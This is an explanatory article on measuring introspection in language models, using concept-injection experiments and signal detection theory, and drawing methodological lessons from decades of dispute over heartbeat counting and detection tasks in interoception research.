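# Testing introspection in language models: measurement lessons from interoception research

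## What does it mean to measure access to an internal state?

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as the heartbeat, breathing or a full stomach. Introspection is a person's ability to tell what they are thinking, intending or feeling. Psychologists have tested interoception since the 1970s, mostly using the heartbeat, which is easy to record and which people cannot directly control. More recently, AI researchers have begun to run similar tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to find out whether a model can report on its own computation. In both fields, researchers rely on reports, which can be correct even when the person or model sensed nothing.

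Neither "interoception" nor "introspection" has one settled meaning. *Exploring the interplay of interoception in emotion, cognition, and mental health* (Ueno, Kimura and colleagues, 2025) includes the interpretation and regulation of bodily signals in interoception, whereas heartbeat tests concern only the sensing of them. Philosophers are more deeply divided over introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes the traditional view that people know their own minds directly and have privileged access to them, meaning information that an otherwise equally informed outsider lacks. On a rival view, people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, by interpreting speech and behavior.

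Language models can produce text that fits either view. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The description covered brainstorming, imagery, rhyme and revision. It also included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. The most likely explanation is that the model was imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training text.

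Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. A valid test should agree with other tests of the same ability but not with tests of different ones. A test can give repeatable scores without being valid. Murphy (2023), in *Interoception*, points out that a person's belief about their heart rate is probably stable too, so a test that measured only the belief could give much the same score from one month to the next.

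### Recording and changing a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. Researchers call these numbers the model's activations, and they call the list that is updated from layer to layer the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers for every token at every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for each possible next token, and the software uses those scores to pick one.

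Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can save these numbers, and can also overwrite them halfway through the computation. The main technique in this field takes two steps. First, the researcher runs the model on a prompt about some concept, say dust, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average activations for a set of other words. What remains is a vector (a list of the same length) that stands roughly for "dust" and little else. In the notation of Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*,

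$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{concept}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{concept}} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbf{h}_b,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the recorded activation list and $B$ is the set of other words. Second, while the model processes an unrelated prompt, the researcher adds the vector back in:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{concept}}.$$

In this technique, called concept injection, the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. All later layers then compute from the altered list, although the input text is unchanged. In a related technique, activation patching, the researcher copies selected activations from one run into another run of the same prompt. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* to find out which components produce a report.

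No experimenter can set a specific internal representation in a person and then ask about it, as Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. The nearest equivalent for the heart is probably an infusion test, which Desmedt, Luminet and colleagues describe in *The New Measures of Interoceptive Accuracy*, a review of the field's methods. Participants receive either isoproterenol, which makes the heart beat faster, or plain saline, without knowing which, and turn a dial to show how strong the sensations are. The test requires a physician, and the drug affects more than the heart. With a model, the researcher knows exactly what changed, where and by how much, and can therefore tell whether a report is correct, but not how the model arrived at it.

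### Four sources of a correct report

Suppose a woman sits quietly for 30 seconds and says that her heart beat 35 times, and a recording shows the same number. She may have felt the beats, in which case she had access to an internal state, meaning that the state caused her report through a route inside her. In *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes*, Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille (2018) list feeling the beats, either in one part of the body or diffusely, among the ways people do such a task.

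The best candidate for access in a model comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recorded the activations of its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1 on text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control prompt, and injected the difference while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported one, and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have picked up the idea. (It managed this sort of thing on about 20% of trials at the best settings, so failure was the normal result.)

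But the woman may have felt nothing. If she knows that a resting heart beats about 70 times a minute, and judges that half a minute has gone by, she can answer 35 by arithmetic. Desmedt and colleagues call this "informed guessing", though "inference" is a better term because she works the answer out entirely from what she knows. Comșa and Shanahan describe a similar case in a language model. A model has no direct access to its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They set the temperature of Gemini Pro 1.0 low and asked it to estimate whether the setting was high or low. It answered "relatively low", on the grounds that its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative. The answer was correct and the reasoning sensible, but anyone reading the same transcript could have reasoned the same way.

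A pure guess can be right without any knowledge of the internal state. In a heartbeat detection task, where people judge whether a series of tones is in time with their heartbeats, a participant who tosses a coin will be right about half the time. Chance is harder to determine when the answer is a word. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 different concepts into Qwen3-235B, a large open model. When the model reported detecting a thought but named the wrong one, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). On trials where the injected concept was "apple", the same guess would have counted as correct. The chance level for naming a concept therefore depends on whether the researchers' list includes the words the model guesses most often, and is not simply one in 821.

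Response bias is a tendency to say yes, or to report more rather than less, whatever the evidence. Two people may feel the same faint sensations in the chest, but one counts every possible heartbeat while the other counts only those they are sure of. Nearly everyone undercounts in heartbeat counting tasks, so the less cautious person usually gets closer to the true number and scores better. In language models, the experiment itself can create the bias. Hahami and colleagues found that injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B pushed it towards "YES" when asked about injected thoughts, and almost as far towards "YES" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

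One respondent can draw on several of these at once, for instance by feeling some of the beats and filling in the rest from a sense of the usual rhythm. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed. Murphy objects that an unknown proportion of the people who do well at heartbeat counting can feel their hearts, and that this proportion probably differs between studies. A better test has to create situations in which access and its substitutes lead to different answers.

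### Ability, belief about ability, and attention

Asking people how well they sense their bodies is different from testing them, but researchers long used the same words for both. In *Knowing your own heart*, Garfinkel, Seth and colleagues (2015) proposed three separate dimensions. Interoceptive accuracy is performance on an objective test such as heartbeat detection. Interoceptive sensibility is a person's own assessment of their ability, which researchers collect through interviews, questionnaires or confidence ratings. Interoceptive awareness is the match between the two, meaning whether people are more confident when they are more accurate.

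In their sample of 80 people, the three corresponded significantly only in the subgroup with the greatest accuracy, so for most participants a self-assessment was a poor guide to performance. This result calls for some caution, because the match can only be as good as the two measures being compared. If the accuracy score partly reflects knowledge of heart rates, a person who knows well what they feel will appear to lack insight.

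Murphy, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Classifying individual differences in interoception*, found a different fault in the three-dimension scheme. Its middle dimension, sensibility, combined confidence ratings, which concern how well a person perceives something, with questionnaires about how often they notice it. Scores on the two do not usually correlate. Murphy and colleagues therefore replaced the three dimensions with a two-by-two scheme that separates what a measure is about from how the researcher obtains it.

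| | Accuracy: is the perception right? | Attention: how often is the body the object of attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective measure | Heartbeat counting or detection task | Sampling people's experience at moments during the day |
| Self-report | Confidence ratings; "I can always accurately perceive when my heart is beating fast" | "During most situations I am aware of how hard my heart is beating" |

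In this scheme, a measure of insight has to compare two cells in the same column. Some earlier studies instead compared an attention questionnaire with an accuracy test and treated the gap as a kind of poor self-knowledge. But an anxious person may attend to their heart all day and still be wrong about what it is doing. Autistic people show an unusual gap between attention and accuracy but a typical match between confidence and accuracy, which makes sense if the two calculations measure different things.

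The scheme carries over to language models fairly well. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it can introspect is giving a self-report about accuracy, which belongs in the lower left cell and provides no evidence about the cell above. A separate statistic, meta-d′, measures how well a respondent's confidence matches its correctness. The attention column also has a counterpart. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that someone might inject thoughts, its answers suggested introspection in just 2 of 50 injection trials. A model may be able to detect something when told to look for it but rarely mention it unprompted, and how often it does so unprompted matters more to anyone who hopes that models will volunteer warnings about themselves.

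### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey set out four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness. The simplest is accuracy, which means the description must be true. Models often fail to meet even this condition, for instance by claiming knowledge they do not have.

Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to. In that case, it would give the same description even if its architecture were different.

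Internality requires that the internal state affect the model's report through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already produced. Lindsey gives the example of a model that notices from its own odd replies that it has been jailbroken (talked out of its safety rules by a user). This is useful, but a reader of the conversation could notice the same thing.

The fourth condition, metacognitive representation, is the most difficult. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about" and continues with "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not recognize its state until the word appeared. Lindsey requires that the model register the fact about its state before or during the report, and not merely translate the state into language. In the injection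 experiments, researchers therefore ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that the experiments do not show the representation itself.

The criteria distinguish some of the four sources of a correct report better than others. Grounding rules out lucky guesses and stock phrases, and internality rules out inference from the model's own output. Response bias is harder to rule out. If an injected vector simply pushes the model towards "yes", that answer is accurate because there was an injection, grounded because the model would not have said "yes" without it, and internal. Only metacognitive representation would rule it out, and nobody can check that criterion from the answers alone.

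Researchers also disagree about what a report must do to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan accept the temperature estimate as a minimal case because the temperature setting caused the report, by way of the text. The estimate fails Lindsey's internality criterion. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require more than privileged access. They say the model must also represent its own states as states, which a simple alarm that goes off when activations grow too large would not do. Zou and colleagues call the detection of an internal change introspective access if it meets Lindsey's conditions. These different standards account for much of the apparent conflict between papers. The term "introspective access" is most useful in a middle sense, for a report that the state causes through a route inside the system and that the system has not worked out from other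 evidence. Under this definition, the temperature estimate counts as inference, and whether an alarm is enough remains a separate question.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Response bias, at least, has a well-developed mathematical treatment. Corneille, Desmedt and colleagues (2020), in *A Heartfelt Response*, explain the need for it with an imaginary eye test. On every one of 100 trials, the letters "HB" flash on a screen for 10 milliseconds, surrounded by visual noise, and the patient says whether they were present. Patient A answers "present" 99% of the time and patient B 1% of the time. If the score is the share of trials answered "present", A appears to have nearly perfect eyesight and B appears nearly blind.

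Yet the two patients may see equally well, or equally badly. To find out, the examiner has to add control trials without letters. If A says "present" on 99% of trials both with and without letters, and B on 1% of both, then neither patient's answer depends on whether the letters are there, and the two differ only in how readily they say yes.

Signal detection theory turns this into numbers. A "yes" on a trial with the signal is a hit, and a "yes" on a control trial is a false alarm. The hit rate is $H$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$. The theory assumes that each trial gives the respondent some amount of internal evidence, and that this amount follows a bell curve across trials of the same type. On control trials, the curve is centred at 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. On signal trials, it has the same width but is shifted to the right by $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). The respondent says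 yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold $k$.

Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.99) \approx 2.33$. The assumptions then give $z(F) = -k$ and $z(H) = d' - k$. Subtracting one from the other makes the threshold disappear:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. Adding them instead gives the criterion,

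$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2} = k - \frac{d'}{2},$$

which is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the curves. A negative $c$ means a respondent who says yes easily, and a positive $c$ means a reluctant one. Corneille and colleagues do not carry out the calculation for their two patients, but it is short, and it helps to vary what the control trials might have shown.

| Patient | "Present" on signal trials ($H$) | "Present" on control trials ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
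|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.33 |
| A | 99% | 50% | 2.33 | −1.16 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.33 |
| B | 1% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 2.71 |

The two rows for A have identical results on the signal trials, and so do the two for B. In the last row B misses the letters 99 times in 100 and still has a $d'$ of 0.76, just over the 0.75 that, according to Desmedt and colleagues, researchers conventionally require before they classify someone as a heartbeat detector. So a patient with 99 misses can have better sight than one with a single miss. (In practice an examiner would need thousands of control trials to tell 0.1% from zero.)

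Rates of 0 and 1 are a problem because $z(0)$ and $z(1)$ are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each number of trials. With no false alarms in 30 control trials, $z(F)$ is then about −2.14, and with none in 100 it is about −2.58. For the same hit rate, $d'$ is therefore 0.44 higher in the longer test, so the number of control trials affects $d'$ even when there are no false alarms. Ferrara considers the opposite extreme, a model that reports a change on every trial, with or without an intervention. Its $d'$ is zero because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal.

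Corneille and colleagues were writing about heartbeat perception. A participant's heart keeps beating throughout a heartbeat counting task, so the task has no control trials, and researchers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. Heartbeat detection tasks can include control trials by playing tones out of time with the heart, which serve the same purpose as a blank screen in a visual task. Researchers who work with models can create control trials most easily, by leaving out the injection.

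A $d'$ above zero rules out pure guessing and a uniform habit of saying yes, but not inference. Someone who takes their own pulse with a finger while judging the tones would get an excellent $d'$ through touch. In injection experiments, $d'$ can also be above zero because the injection makes the model more willing to say yes. The eye test assumes that flashing the letters has no such effect on the patient. Suppose the injection supplies no usable evidence and only lowers the model's threshold by $b$. On control trials $z(F) = -k$ as before, while on injection trials $z(H) = b - k$, so the formula gives $d' = b$ and the shift in bias appears as sensitivity. Control trials without an injection cannot reveal this, because the threshold moves only when the injection is present. The researcher has to keep the injection and change the question to one whose answer is plainly no, as Hahami and colleagues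 did when they asked about breathing underwater.

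## Did people who counted their heartbeats accurately feel them?

Schandry (1981) popularized the heartbeat counting task in a study of whether people who perceive their bodies well also feel emotions more strongly. Participants silently counted their heartbeats during a signalled interval, without taking their pulse, while an electrocardiogram recorded the true number. Those who counted well were more anxious during the experiment and scored higher on a personality scale of emotional lability. The task needs only a heart monitor and a few minutes, and it became the most widely used measure of interoceptive accuracy.

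Researchers usually run it over three intervals of 25, 35 and 45 seconds, and do not tell participants how long each one lasts. The score is one minus the proportional error, averaged over the intervals:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(1-\frac{|\text{actual}_i-\text{reported}_i|}{\text{actual}_i}\right).$$

A perfect count scores 1. Nearly everyone reports too few beats, and their score is the share of beats they reported, so 30 out of 40 gives 0.75. Reporting ten beats too many lowers the score by the same amount as reporting ten too few.

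Take a man with a pulse of 70, whose heart beats about 29, 41 and 52 or 53 times in the three intervals. He feels nothing, but he believes that his pulse is 65 and has a good sense of time, so he reports 27, 38 and 49. His score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{27}{29.2}+\frac{38}{40.8}+\frac{49}{52.5}\right)\approx 0.93.$$

A woman with the same pulse who feels every second beat and reports only those scores about 0.5. The table shows two more people with a pulse of 70.

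| What the person does | Reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing, believes the pulse is 65 | 27, 38, 49 | 0.93 |
| Feels nothing, counts seconds | 25, 35, 45 | 0.86 |
| Feels every second beat and reports only those | 15, 20, 26 | 0.50 |
| Feels every beat, but also counts many sensations that are not beats | 44, 61, 79 | 0.50 |

Brener and Ring (2016) point out in *Towards a psychophysics of interoceptive processes* that Schandry asked participants for the "counted or estimated number of heartbeats", so they were allowed to estimate. Many later researchers dropped "estimated" and asked only for a count. Schandry's participants reported 59 beats a minute on average while their hearts were beating 80 times, and later samples undercounted by similar amounts or more. Brener and Ring find it implausible that normal adults would miscount by this much if they could reliably feel the beats.

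### Changing the heart rate

An experimenter can test whether participants feel their heartbeats or guess the count from what they believe their heart rate to be by changing the rate without their knowledge. The count they report should then change if they feel the beats and stay the same if they are guessing. If participants have pacemakers, the experimenter can change the rate without the drug that an infusion test requires.

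In *Dissociating beliefs about heart rates and actual heart rates*, Windmann, Schonecke and colleagues (1999) tested 50 pacemaker patients, most of them elderly, during a routine check-up. The patients lay on their backs and counted their heartbeats for 30 seconds at a time. The experimenters set the pacemakers by remote control to 50, 75 and 110 beats a minute, in varying order. They changed the rate in small steps so that a sudden jump would not reveal the change.

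| Pacemaker setting | Actual rate | Counted rate, all | Counted, women | Counted, men | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 52 | 50 | 53 | 0.72 |
| 75 | 76 | 54 | 53 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 110 | 109 | 59 | 53 | 65 | 0.54 |

(The actual rate at the lowest setting was above 50 partly because a pacemaker cannot slow a heart that beats faster on its own.)

Between the lowest and highest settings, the patients' hearts sped up by 48 beats a minute and their counts rose by 7. The men counted significantly more at the highest setting. Later papers often describe the counts as unchanged, but that is nearly right only for the women. Some of the men probably felt something, although on average they still missed about 40% of the beats.

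The patients reported much the same number of heartbeats at the two lower settings, although their hearts were beating at different rates. This number was too high for 36% of them at the low setting and for only 10% at the medium setting, but their scores were almost equal because the formula penalizes overcounting and undercounting alike. A researcher who tested only these settings might have concluded that the patients followed their hearts equally well at both. The patients' beliefs were wrong enough to lower the score only at 110. Scores at the low setting also did not significantly predict scores at the high one, although they should if the task measures a stable ability. Age and illness are unlikely to explain the results, because a comparison group of healthy younger people scored about the same as the patients at the medium setting.

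Posture changes the heart rate as well. Ring and Brener (1996), in *Influence of beliefs about heart rate and actual heart rate*, had people count both lying down and standing up. On average, their hearts beat 70 times a minute lying down and 86 times standing, but they counted 50 and 48. These averages would give scores of about 0.71 lying down and 0.56 standing. Earlier researchers had attributed such differences to the heart pumping more blood with each beat when a person lies down, which should make the beats easier to feel. The counts suggest a simpler explanation. People reported about 50 beats a minute in either position, and their actual heart rate was closer to 50 when they were lying down.

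The effect of exercise is harder to interpret. Brener and Ring describe a study in which people undercounted their heartbeats by 36% at rest but by only 23% after exercise. If they had kept reporting the same number, the error would have grown as their hearts sped up, so they must have reported more beats. They may have felt the stronger beats, or they may have raised their estimates because they knew that exercise makes the heart beat faster, a clue the pacemaker patients didn't have.

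Ring and Brener tried to separate the two explanations by asking participants beforehand how they thought posture and exercise affected their heart rates. The counts were closer to these beliefs than to the actual rates. In a regression, beliefs and actual heart rate each predicted the counts independently of the other, and in 1996 the researchers concluded that people used both beliefs and sensations. Twenty years later they wrote that counting scores had little to do with heartbeat sensations, which goes further than their regression supports.

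### Changing the belief

The reverse experiment changes people's beliefs about their heart rate without changing the heart rate itself. In *Effects of heartbeat feedback on beliefs about heart rate*, Ring, Brener and colleagues (2015) gave participants either immediate or delayed feedback. Immediate feedback marked each heartbeat as it happened, so it could in principle teach people which sensations to attend to. Delayed feedback conveyed the same heart rate but was out of step with the beats, so it could only correct people's beliefs. Both kinds improved counting by similar amounts. If immediate feedback had trained people to feel their hearts, it should have helped more.

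False feedback about heart rate can also affect counting. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback*, Phillips, Jones and colleagues (1999) showed 60 men fast, slow or no feedback before they counted their heartbeats. The men who saw slow feedback scored worse than the others, as one would expect if believing their hearts were slow made them report even fewer beats than people usually do. The feedback had no effect on a heartbeat detection task. Beliefs can also raise the perceived rate. In *Heart Is Deceitful Above All Things*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2024) used tapping and silent counting and found that people who expected a threat perceived an increase in heart rate that was not real.

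Outside the laboratory, people differ in how much they know about heart rates, and this can create correlations that look like differences in how well people sense their bodies. For example, more intelligent people tend to score better at heartbeat counting. In a sample of 134 people, Murphy, Millgate and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge of resting heart rate*, found that knowledge of the average resting heart rate accounted for this link.

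These experiments show that beliefs about heart rate are enough to change the score. They don't rule out that feeling heartbeats also contributes, because a participant who felt half the beats and guessed the rest would also improve after learning their true heart rate.

### Counting seconds

To guess a heartbeat count from a belief about heart rate, a person also needs some idea of how much time has passed. For years, defenders of the task could point out that, in most studies, people who were good at estimating time were not noticeably better at counting heartbeats.

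Desmedt, Corneille and colleagues (2020), in *Contribution of Time Estimation and Knowledge to Heartbeat Counting Task Performance*, argue that comparing accuracy at counting heartbeats with accuracy at estimating time was the wrong test. If two people feel no heartbeats and count seconds perfectly instead, the one with a pulse of 60 scores 1 and the one with a pulse of 80 scores 0.75, only because their heart rates differ. In a group of such people, accuracy at estimating time would not predict the counting score, even though everyone was counting seconds. The better check is to correlate the raw number of heartbeats people report with the raw number of seconds they report when asked to count seconds.

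In a Belgian sample of 120 students, this correlation was .41. The number of beats the students reported also correlated at .27 with what they believed their resting heart rate to be, and at .24 with their actual heart rate. So their counts were more closely related to their sense of time than to their actual heart rate, although nobody seems to have tested whether the difference between .41 and .24 is more than chance.

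Time estimation may also explain part of the undercounting. In studies that Brener and Ring review, people asked to estimate their current heart rate are on average within a few beats of the truth, so misjudging the rate would not by itself make them miss a third of the beats. But the Belgian students counted only about 48 seconds for every minute that passed. Someone who counts seconds that slowly and tries to count 75 beats a minute will report 60.

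However, a correlation of .41 is far from perfect, and it does not show how many students were counting seconds. It could come from a few students who only counted seconds or from a larger number who sometimes did. The causation might also run the other way, if people use their heartbeats to judge time. Desmedt and colleagues think this unlikely because the correlation almost disappeared when they told the same students to report only the beats they felt.

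### The dispute of 2020

The most contentious evidence came from the scores themselves. Zamariola, Maurage and colleagues (2018), in *Interoceptive Accuracy Scores from the Heartbeat Counting Task are Problematic*, pooled four experiments with 572 students and made four criticisms:

- About 95% of the students reported too few beats, so the score mostly measured how far they undercounted. Only 25 students reported too many, and 22 of those were among the top fifth of scorers.
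- Actual and reported heart rates correlated at only .16 across the sample.
- Students with slower hearts got better scores (r = −.36).
- Scores were lower in the 45-second interval (about 0.60) than in the two shorter ones (about 0.65). People also tend to underestimate longer stretches of time by more, which suggests that some were relying on a sense of time.

To support the second criticism, Zamariola and colleagues sorted the students into five groups by score and calculated the correlation between actual and reported heart rates within each group. The correlation was .50 among the lowest scorers, .95 in the middle group and .88 among the highest. They concluded that the score could not distinguish between people in the top 60%.

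Two groups replied in the same journal. Ainley, Tsakiris and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on "Zamariola et al., (2018), Interoceptive Accuracy Scores are Problematic"*, accepted only that people count too few beats. They argued that the correlations were spurious because the score is a ratio with the actual number of beats in its denominator. They also argued that heart rates had differed between the intervals, which would undermine the fourth criticism, and data from their own laboratories showed no such effect. Zimprich, Nusser and Pollatos (2020), in *Are interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task problematic?*, reanalysed the students' data with methods better suited to ratios and found the problems less serious than they had appeared.

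The critics, now writing as Corneille and colleagues, fully conceded the analysis of the five groups. Zimprich and colleagues had pointed out that the spread of heart rates and of counts differed between the groups. Correcting for this removed almost all the differences. Ainley and colleagues had repeated the sorting and obtained a different pattern. The critics found that they themselves had caused the discrepancy by inadvertently computing each student's score from average rates instead of averaging the scores from the three intervals. The two versions of the score correlate at .985, but switching between them moved 3.8% of the students into another group and changed the result drastically.

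The analysis probably couldn't have answered the question anyway. If a group of students all score close to 0.65 by undercounting, each must have reported about 65% of their heartbeats. Actual and reported rates within the group will therefore correlate strongly, whether the students felt the beats or guessed. The top groups mix people who counted too few with people who counted too many, which weakens the correlation. The size of the correlation thus depends mainly on how the researcher forms the groups.

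The critics also conceded some smaller points. They had described the order of the intervals as random when it was only partly random, and they agreed that the effect of interval length is small. They stood by their other claims and reported two more datasets to support them, one from their own laboratory and one from Geoffrey Bird's in the United Kingdom.

| Sample | Instructions | Share who undercounted | Actual vs reported rate ($r$) | Score vs heart rate ($r$) |
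|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 572 people | Count heartbeats | 95% | .16 | −.36 |
| Belgium, 120 people | Count heartbeats | 97% | .24 | −.32 |
| The same 120 people | Count only felt heartbeats | 100% | −.01 | −.21 |
| United Kingdom, 194 people | Do not guess or count seconds | 96% | .21 | .00 |

The defenders are right that a low correlation between actual and reported heart rates across people is compatible with real but unequal sensitivity. Suppose one person has a pulse of 60 and feels nearly every beat, while another has a pulse of 80 and feels half of them. They report 58 and 40. The person with the faster heart reports fewer beats, even though both counted only beats they felt. Corneille and colleagues accept the principle, but reply that Schandry himself used the same kind of correlation in 1993 as evidence for the task.

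The argument about ratios is weaker. If people reported a constant share of their heartbeats, whether their hearts were fast or slow, the score would not depend on heart rate, even though actual heartbeats are in its denominator. The negative correlation arises only when reported beats rise less than proportionally with heart rate. The regression that Zamariola and colleagues published implies that a student whose heart beat ten times a minute faster reported roughly two more beats, whereas a constant share of 65% would have meant six or seven more. The statistical artefact therefore occurs because people's counts barely depend on their heart rates. The British sample is an exception, since its scores were unrelated to heart rate. This counts in the task's favour, but the critics reported it without dwelling on it.

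The statistical dispute rested on a disagreement about what "accuracy" means. Ainley and colleagues regarded overcounting as irrelevant because people who do it would be "hallucinating heartbeats that were never actually experienced". The critics replied that false sensations matter a great deal, for instance in patients with health anxiety, and that the formula gives some people who overcount excellent scores. Ainley and colleagues also thought it was a good sign if people with stronger heartbeats scored better. To the critics, this was like testing eyesight with some patients sitting closer to the chart than others.

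### What can be said for the task

Ring and Brener, two of the task's opponents, offer a better defence of it than any in the 2020 exchange. In *Heartbeat Counting is Unrelated to Heartbeat Detection* (2018), they acknowledge that a lifetime of felt heartbeats is one possible source of beliefs about heart rate. A person who often notices their heart would then know its usual rate better and give a more accurate count, even on a day when they felt nothing. On this view, beliefs about heart rate reflect sensitivity to heartbeats, so they don't contaminate the measure.

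Some people may well have learned their heart rate by feeling it. But others learn it from a watch or a nurse and get the same score. Even when the belief comes from past sensations, the heart's present state does not cause the report, so the person has good information about their heart in general but no access to what it is doing now. The pacemaker patients showed this when their hearts sped up and their counts hardly changed.

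Defenders of the counting task also cite several studies in which people who scored well showed different electrical brain responses to their own heartbeats from people who scored badly. This suggests that the task has some connection with how the brain processes heartbeats. Ring and Brener object that attention, arousal and effort also affect these responses. A person who tries hard might show a larger response to each beat and, separately, make a more careful guess at the count.

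In 2021, Schulz and colleagues concluded that the task was valid after all, partly because scores in their sample of 49 people were not significantly related to accuracy at estimating time. In *The Validity Issues of the Heartbeat Counting Task Are Not Ruled Out*, Desmedt, Luminet and colleagues (2023) replied that this was the same faulty comparison as before, in a small sample that had received strict instructions. They also noticed that the participants scored 0.77 on average, although studies with strict instructions usually report averages below 0.50. The participants may have learned their heart rates from a detection task they had done first, in which people listen to their own heart rate as a series of tones, just as people learn them from feedback.

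A small minority may feel their heartbeats well enough to count them. *Accurate heartbeat perception in panic disorder* (1997) describes 60 people, nine of whom perceived their heart rates accurately. Seven of the nine had panic disorder. Among everyone else, perceived and actual rates were unrelated.

### Asking only for felt beats

Most students in *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes* reported a mixture of feeling and guessing, even though the instructions had asked for a count and not an estimate. Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille gave 123 students the usual instructions, then asked them how they had counted. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), their ratings averaged 3.6 for counting beats felt in a specific part of the body and 3.0 for estimating when they felt nothing, and 91.8% said they had estimated at least some of the time. If people guess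 because the instructions allow it, the natural remedy is to tell them not to.

The students then repeated the task with new instructions. The experimenter told them that they might feel all of their heartbeats, some or none, and added, "I really insist that you only count what you feel." The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.30. It fell further for students who said they had relied more on estimating, which suggests that their descriptions of their own strategies were at least partly correct. In the later analysis of the same students, the new instructions reduced the correlation between reported beats and reported seconds from .41 to .08, and the correlation with believed heart rate from .27 to .02. In the British sample, where milder instructions told people not to count seconds or guess, the correlation with seconds was .19.

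The stricter instructions therefore reduce guessing, and Corneille and colleagues recommend them for that reason. But the remaining 0.30 may not be an accurate measure of what people felt, because a person who hears the experimenter insist on felt beats may also become more cautious and stop counting faint sensations that they would have counted a few minutes earlier. Desmedt and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened.

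Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much caution it would take. Treat each heartbeat as a signal trial, and ignore any beats that people count by mistake. The score is then a hit rate, so $z(H) = d' - k$, with $k$ now the threshold for counting a sensation as a beat. Since $z(0.61) \approx 0.28$ and $z(0.30) \approx -0.52$, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations in the threshold would produce the whole drop, with no change in sensitivity and no guessing under either set of instructions. That is a large shift, and it would not by itself explain why the students' counts stopped depending on their sense of time. The likeliest explanation is that they guessed less and also became more cautious, in proportions that nobody can work out from the scores. (The eye test with no blank trials has the same flaw.)

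In 1995, Ehlers and colleagues showed that caution affects scores even when people are not supposed to guess. They asked one group to report all the heartbeats they felt and another to report only those they felt with confidence, and the second group scored much lower. Some people may also count more freely than others, whatever they are counting. *Increasing familiarity with the heartbeat counting task* reports that 79 people who did the task seven times scored about the same throughout, and that their scores correlated at .27 with their scores on a visual counting task.

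The stricter instructions did not bring people's counts closer to their heart rates either. Among the Belgian students, the correlation between actual and reported rates was .24 before the change and −.01 after it. Part of the earlier correlation may have come from students who used what they knew about their own heart rates. Once they stopped, the number of sensations reported varied greatly from person to person and had no apparent relation to their heart rates.

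The instructions also affect the kind of finding for which Schandry devised the task. *Popular psychology task fails to link heartbeat perception with anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 78 experiments, in which Parfenov, Baranova and Duncan found no relation between counting scores and either depression or difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. More anxious people tended to score very slightly higher, but only in studies that used the original instructions. The typical experiment had a 6 or 7% chance of detecting effects this small, so conflicting results in earlier decades were to be expected. Duncan concludes only that this task is no use for finding out whether anxiety is related to how people sense their hearts.

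## Do better heartbeat tests solve the problem?

Knowing one's heart rate helps greatly in counting heartbeats, but it does not reveal when each beat occurs. Heartbeat detection tasks therefore test timing. In the two-choice version, which dates from the 1970s, a participant hears about ten tones, one after each heartbeat, and says whether they were in time with the heart. The tones come about 200 milliseconds after the R-wave (the sharp spike in an electrocardiogram that marks the start of the heart's contraction) on some trials, and about 500 milliseconds after it on the others. Both series run at the participant's own heart rate, so someone who knows the rate but feels nothing can only guess. The trials with late tones serve as controls, so researchers can calculate d′.

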